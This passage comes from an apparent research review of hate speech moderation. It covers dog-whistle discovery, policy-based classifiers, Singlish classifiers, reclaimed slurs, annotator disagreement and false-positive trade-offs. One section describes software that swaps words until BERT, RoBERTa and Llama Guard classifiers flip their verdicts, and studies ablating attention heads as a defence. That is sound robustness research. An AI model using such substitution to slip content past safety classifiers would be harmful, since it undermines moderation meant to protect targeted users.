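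Older methods scored below 6% on every collection. On the tweets, the cautious version of EarShot found about two of the roughly 140 remaining terms. The generous version found about 85, but by my calculation they were scattered among some 9,000 suggestions, which would take a reviewer 150 hours to read at a minute each.

A hate speech classifier was the best filter on both Gab and Twitter, but Sasse and colleagues observed that on Gab it kept mostly overt slurs, which works against the goal of finding coded terms. Their programs also favoured older, better-known terms over recent ones and missed expressions with many ordinary uses, including the name Willie Horton.

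The benchmark can overstate or understate how well language models find dog whistles. Every term they had to find was already on a published list, which they may have seen in training, and any new dog whistle they found would have counted as a mistake. The three models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones might do much better.

In *From 124 Million Tokens to 1,021 Neologisms*, Rossini and van der Plas (2026) searched for new words of every kind, without a starting list. They extracted 124.6 million different strings from 527 million Reddit posts written between 2005 and 2024. Their program discarded everything that appeared in reference vocabularies from before 2015, then removed likely typing errors, rare strings and foreign words. Three language models voted on the remaining 174,973 candidates, and a fourth, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked the 10,499 that the vote had labelled new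 words, leaving 1,021. Rossini read all of these and judged 599, or 58.7%, to be genuine new words or names.

Producing a list short enough for one person to read is an achievement, but the pipeline found only 20 (37.7%) of 53 documented words that first appeared after 2015. The vocabulary filter caused 26 of the 33 misses by excluding words whose spelling already existed with another meaning. The pipeline missed "doggo", a playful word for a dog, because Wiktionary already listed an old adverb with the same spelling.

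This weakness matters a great deal for hate speech because dog whistles are existing expressions, which the filter removes at the start. The program also drops strings with digits or symbols, which excludes much algospeak, and it cannot detect phrases. It is best suited to cryptolects that keep adding new words, such as that of incels. Even there, it considers only words that occur at least 100 times, and its output does not separate a group's insults from internet jokes.

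### Working from a written policy

Once moderators know what a term means, they need a way to apply that knowledge without retraining a classifier. In *Classification is a RAG problem*, Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) tested a system that reads a post, retrieves the relevant passages of a written hate speech policy and decides whether the post breaks it. The team works for Contextual AI, which makes the system.

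On HateCheck's short test sentences, the system had an F1 of 98.8%. OpenAI's moderation service scored slightly higher, at 99.6%, when the researchers counted only its hate categories. The researchers then added three groups that many policies leave out to the policy's list: Trump voters, homeless people and furries (fans of animal characters with human traits). They changed nothing else in the policy. On 1,380 new sentences they created about these groups, the system's F1 was 97.2%. Llama Guard 3, restricted to its hate category, scored 42.0%, but the comparison is unfair because the researchers left it on its default rules, which did not protect all three groups.

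The researchers then ran another kind of paired test, keeping the sentences the same but removing one group at a time from the list of protected groups. The system correctly allowed 97% to 99% of the sentences about the removed group. But the edits also affected groups whose protection had not changed. Removing homeless people from the list lowered the detection rate for attacks on Trump voters from 94.1% to 85.0%. After furries were removed, the system wrongly flagged 25% of harmless sentences about Trump voters, up from 15%. Anyone who edits a policy therefore needs to rerun the tests for every group.

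Adding a glossary of coded terms to such a policy would be easy, but Willats and colleagues did not try it, and HateCheck contains little coded language. A glossary would help with terms someone has already explained, but not with soft hate. GPT-5-mini missed much of the soft hate even when its prompt defined hate broadly.

### Training on local language

Where a community writes in its own variety of a language, developers can train a classifier on local posts. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024), from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, did this for Singlish, an English creole with words from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. General moderation tools miss some Singlish insults, such as a slur for Indian nationals that is the abbreviation of a trade agreement between Singapore and India.

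Foo and Khoo collected 8.9 million comments from two online forums and selected 138,000, half of them from threads likely to contain unsafe material. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 labelled the selected comments, with a prompt that explained common offensive Singlish terms. The basic safe-or-unsafe classifier used only the 99,597 comments on which all three models agreed.

LionGuard scored 0.819 on the area under the precision–recall curve, which combines precision and detection rate over all thresholds. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.675, Perspective 0.588 and Llama Guard 0.459. For hateful comments alone, LionGuard scored 0.480 and the best of the others 0.228. At a threshold of 0.5, LionGuard caught 81% of the unsafe comments and OpenAI's service 56%, though LionGuard's flags were right less often (63% against 74%).

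The same three models labelled the training and test comments, which gave LionGuard an advantage. It had learned to match their labels, and the test left out the comments on which they disagreed, which were probably the hardest. Foo and Khoo also asked 95 local workers to label 11,997 of the comments, with three workers labelling each one. All three agreed on whether a comment was unsafe only 52.9% of the time. When the workers were unanimous and the models were too, their labels matched on 94.1% of comments, but only 3,332 of the 11,997 comments met that condition.

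Local labels seem to have mattered more than training on local text. A general-purpose language model with a simple classifier on top did best, while a model already trained on informal Singlish text did far worse, scoring 0.194. Further training on 500,000 unlabelled Singaporean comments made almost no difference. In de Kock and colleagues' study, similar training on extremist forums brought modest gains, so its value may depend on the model and the task.

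Foo and Khoo warn that LionGuard will become less effective as Singlish changes. They propose updating the labelling prompt, relabelling new comments and retraining. That is cheaper than hiring labellers, but someone who knows the new slang must still notice it and write it into the prompt.

### Switching off parts of a classifier

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) looked for the parts of a classifier that cause its errors, rather than adding knowledge to it. They studied attention heads, small components that pass information between the words of a text. They fine-tuned two encoder classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, on Jigsaw's human-written comments and, separately, on ToxiGen's machine-written statements. Software with access to the classifiers' internals then replaced words until the classification flipped, which reduced accuracy on the altered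 texts to nearly zero. Furniturewala and Zubiaga switched off each of the 144 heads in turn to see which ones made the errors possible.

Switching off a single head in the RoBERTa model for Jigsaw comments raised its accuracy on the altered texts from 0.2% to 70.6%. Switching off two heads lowered its accuracy on ordinary comments by only 0.6 points.

Most of that recovery must come from harmless comments that the classifier had wrongly flagged, rather than toxic ones it had missed. The researchers started with 7,400 comments, of which 583 were toxic, and the software flipped the verdict on 2,415. At least 1,832 of those, or 76%, must therefore have been harmless comments that the classifier now flagged. Switching off a head that helps the model recognise toxicity makes it flag fewer comments, which corrects such false alarms.

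The small drop in accuracy on ordinary comments is also misleading, because only 7.9% of them were toxic. A program that labelled every comment non-toxic would have scored 92.1%, not far below the model's 93.9% with two heads switched off. When the researchers varied the share of toxic comments, switching off the heads lowered accuracy by 1.7 points where 10% were toxic and by 36.9 points where 90% were. The method could easily make this classifier worse at detecting hidden hostility.

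On ToxiGen, switching off two attention heads raised accuracy on the altered texts to about 30%. Further training on altered texts raised it to 45% for BERT and 59% for RoBERTa, with almost no loss on the originals. For Llama Guard 2, a guard model from 2024, switching off one of 1,024 heads recovered 37.3 points. The researchers did not measure whether this reduced accuracy on unaltered text, and none of these tests involved slang.

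### Upkeep and place in a moderation system

The defences differ most in what a platform must do to keep them working.

| Defence | What it needs | What makes it go out of date | Tested on unseen slang? | Tested on machine-written text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy in the prompt | A capable language model and a longer prompt | New ways of encoding, which appear more slowly than new words | Recent posts, but not chosen for unfamiliar terms | No |
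| Generated background | A language model call for every post | Events and terms after the model's training | No | No |
| Web search | A search service and a model trained to use it | Little, if the web explains the term | Yes | Apparently, but not imitations of a group |
| Term discovery | A large archive and human reviewers | Each new term, so the search must run regularly | Held-out terms, mostly documented already | No |
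| Written policy | A detailed policy and tests for every group | New terms that nobody has added | No | Template sentences only |
| Local training | Thousands of labelled local posts | Gradual change in the language | No | No |
| Switching off heads | Access to the model's internals | Any retraining | No | Yes, on ToxiGen |

Several of these methods are too slow or expensive to run on every post. A platform could run them only on posts selected by a fast classifier, as OpenAI does with its reasoning model for some harms, but this could waste most of their benefit for coded language. Alibaba Cloud's service caught 26.3% of the toxic sentences in Cui and colleagues' test. If SeTox saw only those sentences and caught its usual 92.9% of them, the whole system would catch about 24% of the toxic sentences.

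The first stage therefore needs a way to choose which harmless-looking posts to pass on. It could check posts against a list of newly found terms and send any match to the slower model, without treating the match as a verdict. The list could then contain many wrong entries, because a wrong entry would use some computation instead of removing someone's post. EarShot's 9,000 suggestions would still be too many if they included common words, but reviewers could quickly discard those and leave the doubtful cases to the model.

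## False positives and reclaimed words

Suppose someone posts a photo of a Pride march with the caption "So many queers in one street". A marcher could write that with affection, or someone who hates the marchers could write it with disgust. A classifier that reads only the caption must give both posts the same label, so it will be wrong about one of them.

To classify both correctly, the detector would need information about who wrote the caption, who it was for and how people in that setting normally use the word. Even knowing that the writer is gay would not be enough, because people sometimes use a slur to demean others in their own group. Many posts contain hints, such as "we" or a rainbow emoji, but many others do not.

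### How members of the targeted groups read the same posts

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, released in April 2026, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues measured how much judgments of a slur depend on who wrote the post. They took 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word (aimed at Black people), the f-word (gay men) and the b-word (women). They recruited 21 annotators from communities that have reclaimed these words, through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers. The annotators judged whether each slur was reclaimed and whether it was derogatory. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech, first if the author belonged to the group the slur targets and then if the author did not.

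The table gives the annotators' agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The last two columns give the average gap between Perspective's score for identity attacks and the share of annotators who would report the post.

| Slur | Agreement on "derogatory" | Agreement on "reclaimed" | Gap from Perspective, author in the group | Gap from Perspective, author outside it |
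|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-word | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| n-word | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Perspective's scores for posts containing the n-word were much closer to the annotators' judgments when the annotators imagined an outsider writing the posts. It gave every one of these posts a score of at least 0.40.

When the imagined author changed but the wording and Perspective's score stayed the same, the average gap grew from 0.14 to 0.42. The share of annotators who would report an n-word post must therefore have shifted by at least 28 percentage points on average (0.42 − 0.14), depending only on who they imagined had written it. No detector could infer that difference from the post's text alone.

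Annotators also disagreed when they imagined the same author. They agreed no more than chance would predict on whether an n-word post was reclaimed. Interviews with seven of them suggest why. One trans interviewee, for example, did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging to gay men. Chance and colleagues conclude that disagreement is part of how communities understand these words, and that belonging to a group does not make someone's label a gold standard.

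The sample is small, and AI researchers are not typical social media users. The team also chose posts that Detoxify had rated either highly toxic or not toxic, so borderline posts are missing. But a broader sample of people would probably have disagreed at least as much.

### Whether definitions help language models

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested nine systems on the same 300 posts. Four were general language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildLlama), four were built for moderation (OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), and the ninth was Perspective. None of the language models is newer than 2024.

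The annotators' majority verdict served as the correct answer, and it classed about 59% of the posts as reclaimed. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's endpoint beat that, and only when their prompts included definitions. The systems' agreement with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance level.

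WildGuard did worst, flagging every post that used a reclaimed word. But its developers built it to check requests to chatbots, and Chance and Chang counted any post it called a harmful request as "derogatory". The result is a good reason not to use WildGuard on social media posts, but it is weak evidence about whether the model can tell reclaimed uses of a word from derogatory ones.

All the systems did badly on the n-word, where nearly every kappa was negative. Chance and Chang see this as a burden that falls especially on Black users. Perspective's high scores for n-word posts support that concern, but the kappas are weak evidence for it. The annotators agreed with each other on these posts no more than they would have at random, so a different panel might have reached quite different majority verdicts. Even an excellent model could not have matched the panel's verdicts reliably.

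Chance and Chang tested whether explanations help by giving each system that accepts instructions two prompts. The basic prompt asked whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory, and the longer one defined both terms. The definitions raised F1 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2, OpenAI's endpoint and ShieldGemma, and lowered it for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. Chance and Chang report gains of 0.11 to 0.27 but elsewhere call ShieldGemma's rise of 0.19 the largest, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain.

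ShieldGemma's results show how a higher F1 score can mislead. Its longer version added a sentence to its hate speech policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. This lowered its average estimate of the probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the two drops were almost equal (0.15 and 0.13). ShieldGemma had been flagging too many posts in a collection where most were reclaimed, so lowering its estimates for both kinds of post raised its F1 from 0.45 to 0.64. On a forum where most posts are attacks, the same change would mostly let more attacks through.

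Some of the general models' improvement may come from the longer prompt's instruction to assume that the author belonged to the group, and not from its definitions. The annotators had made this assumption when they labelled the posts, but the basic prompt did not include it, so models given that prompt had a different task from the annotators. A third prompt with the instruction alone would show how much of the improvement comes from it.

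The definitions clearly changed the models' explanations. Words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", became common, and remarks specific to each slur mostly disappeared. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions affect how models justify a verdict more than how they reach it, and that a definition cannot replace knowledge of the context.

Their results for OpenAI's endpoint may come from another model, because they describe it as answering prompts in words, while OpenAI documents it as returning only flags and scores. They also treat Llama Guard 3 as impossible to instruct, although users can override the built-in list of harms in its successor, Llama Guard 4.

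### Clues from outside the post

If the text alone is not enough, a detector could also consider where the post appeared. *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* (Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths, 2022) tested this on 39,811 Reddit comments from 2007 to 2019, each containing a word that can be a slur. People had sorted the comments into four groups: derogatory uses, reclaimed uses, other harmless uses such as quotation, and words that only look like slurs. For example, one slur for transgender people is also car enthusiasts' short form of "transmission", so it is probably harmless in a forum about Hondas.

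The encoder classifier BERT wrongly flagged 47.2% of reclaimed uses when trained on the comments alone, and 39.6% when trained on the comments together with the name of the subreddit (a Reddit forum) where each appeared. It caught 88.1% of the derogatory uses either way, so the improvement did not come from flagging fewer comments of both kinds.

The gain is small, since only 553 comments were reclaimed uses and the drop amounts to about 42 comments. Across the whole collection, the subreddit name corrected 1,364 errors and introduced 1,067 new ones. Kurrek and colleagues spread each subreddit's comments over the training and test data, so the classifier had often learned about a forum before being tested on it. The subreddit name would help less with a newly created forum.

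Information about a post's author seems an even more natural clue, but so far it has helped surprisingly little. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 19 teams built systems to recognise reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs. Five native speakers labelled each of the 4,983 posts. The table shows the results for systems that used only the text.

| Language | Share of posts that were reclaimed | Annotators' agreement (alpha) | Best macro F1 |
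|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 19% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 15% | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| English | 9% | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The systems did best where the annotators agreed most, though the Italian data also contained easier clues. One altered spelling of an Italian slur appeared dozens of times in the test posts, always as a reclaimed use, while "trans" was almost never reclaimed. Because the wording often revealed whether a use was reclaimed, a simple system that counts words and letter sequences achieved strong results, as Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza (2026) report in *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE*. The organisers had also selected posts with words such as "pride" and "rainbow", which probably made reclaimed uses easier to recognise than they are elsewhere.

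For Italian and Spanish, teams could also use the authors' profile biographies. Of the 24 entries that can be compared, including the organisers' baselines, 15 scored lower with the biographies, and no entry gained more than about 0.03. Teams blamed generic biographies, which mention a home town or a love of music but nothing relevant.

In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge from each tweet and its author's biography whether the author seemed close to the LGBTQ+ community, and used those guesses to train part of their classifier. In their own tests, the classifier did no better than an ordinary one (0.88 against 0.90 in Italian, and 0.64 against 0.67 in Spanish).

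Even if this worked, a platform would have to estimate its users' sexual orientation, and a leak of that data could endanger them in some countries. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the problems of privacy and consent, and used the guesses only for training. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identity at all, because it supports surveillance. A rule could instead excuse a slur when the post itself sounds like a group member's writing, but a language model can imitate the features that such a rule depends on.

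### What a false positive rate means on a platform

Most of the posts that detectors screen are harmless, which greatly increases the number of wrong flags. In this invented example, a platform receives 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 (1%) are hateful, and its detector catches 90% of the hateful posts. The table compares two false positive rates.

| | False positive rate of 5% | False positive rate of 0.5% |
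|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong flags (out of 99,000 harmless posts) | 4,950 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are right (precision) | about 15% | about 65% |

At a false positive rate of 5%, more than five out of six flagged posts are harmless, even though the detector sounds accurate. Cutting the rate to 0.5% makes most flags correct.

The 5% figure is plausible. In Hartmann and colleagues' 2024 tests for *Lost in Moderation*, Amazon's service wrongly flagged 7.5% of the harmless texts in the collection of long comments. On HateXplain's short posts, the five commercial services wrongly flagged between 41% and 77% of the harmless texts. Those harmless texts often mention minorities or contain slurs, so error rates should be much lower on ordinary posts about football or cooking. Perspective similarly raised many false alarms on GPT-4's profane but friendly texts.

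A low overall false positive rate can also hide a high rate for one community. Suppose that 1,000 of the 99,000 harmless posts contain a reclaimed slur, and that the detector wrongly flags 40% of them, about the rate that Kurrek and colleagues measured with subreddit names. That produces 400 wrong flags. If the overall false positive rate is 0.5%, only 95 wrong flags remain for the other 98,000 harmless posts, a rate of about 0.1%. Platforms therefore need to measure false positives separately for each community.

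### Which errors matter more

Some people would flag a group's vocabulary widely and accept the false alarms, because a missed attack harms its targets. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that missed hate speech makes targeted users feel less safe and can drive them off a platform. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, summarise findings that Facebook's lack of moderation contributed to the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar. They also cite research on how unmoderated harassment silences marginalised users, which free-expression arguments against wide flagging have to take into account.

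Others would accept more missed hate speech, because wrong flags often affect the people moderation is supposed to protect. Kurrek and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which drag queens' Twitter accounts received higher average toxicity ratings than accounts associated with white nationalists. Chance and colleagues describe Black users censoring themselves to avoid suppression. Dai and colleagues cite reports of marginalised users losing posts that discussed hate speech while the hate speech stayed up.

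The disagreement depends partly on how many wrong flags are as bad as one miss. Suppose raising the threshold in the example cuts the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5%, but also lowers the detection rate from 90% to 60%. The platform then misses 300 more hateful posts and wrongly flags 4,455 fewer harmless ones. The lower threshold is better only if a missed post does more harm than about 15 wrong flags (4,455 ÷ 300). If a flag deletes the post, many people would say a missed post does not do that much harm. If a flag only sends the post to a reviewer, 15 wrong flags for each extra hateful post caught seems reasonable. For direct threats, the lower threshold might be better even if flags delete posts.

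There is a strong argument that false positives on reclaimed slurs and group names silence the people a hate speech detector is meant to protect. The argument is much weaker for the vocabulary of a hateful forum. Removing every post that contains an incel term would also remove incels' exercise advice, posts by journalists and former members who quote the terms, and posts by outsiders who use "Chad" as a joke. These are real harms, but few of them fall on women as a group. A platform could sensibly set a lower flagging threshold for forum slang than for reclaimed slurs and group names.

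### Human review, community rules and limits on reach

Having people review flagged posts reduces the harm from each wrong flag. Jigsaw advised against using its Perspective tool without human oversight, and Chance and Chang recommend human review wherever a post's meaning depends on who is speaking. In the example, reviewers who spent a minute on each flagged post would need about 98 hours at the 5% rate and 23 hours at the 0.5% rate.

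Reviewers can still reach the wrong verdict. Hartmann and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too much, which would lead reviewers to confirm wrong flags. Reviewers also need to see more than the post. *Needling Through the Threads* (Liu, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2026) presents a tool that summarises the activity and toxicity of whole Reddit discussions. Ten moderators who tried it found it useful for keeping track of context, but the study did not measure whether it led to better decisions about slurs. If members of a community agree no more than chance would predict on whether a slur in a post is reclaimed, the outcome will often depend on which reviewer gets the post. Assigning several reviewers to each post would make the verdicts more stable but would multiply the hours of work.

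Platforms could also let each community set its own rules. Kurrek and colleagues' results suggest that even a forum's name helps a classifier slightly, and moderators know far more about the forum than its name. This could work well for a gay men's forum that wants to allow the f-word. But members of a forum that exists to attack gay men would also want to allow it, so the platform still has to set limits that no community can waive. Communities are also divided, and a rule made by the majority would overrule members like the trans interviewee who did not share in reclaiming the word.

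Some platforms let users choose what they see, for example by setting a toxicity threshold or hiding certain words, so members of the same group can choose differently. Chance and colleagues point out that this also shifts the work of avoiding abuse onto its targets, and that a switch for hiding the n-word would hide Black users' friendly posts along with the attacks. Personal filters also leave threats and incitement visible to others.

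Platforms can also leave a post up but show it to fewer people. Hartmann and colleagues list this as an alternative to deletion, along with warning labels, age limits and temporary holds, but they tested none of them. Followers might still see a wrongly flagged post, so the author would lose less than with deletion. But the number of errors would stay the same, and at a 5% rate the platform in the example would still hide 4,950 harmless posts from part of their audience. Authors may not notice, in which case they cannot appeal. Chance and colleagues cite research in which Black, trans and gender-nonconforming users already complain of such "shadow banning". Limiting reach also does little against coded hate within a closed group, whose members read one another's posts without the platform recommending them.
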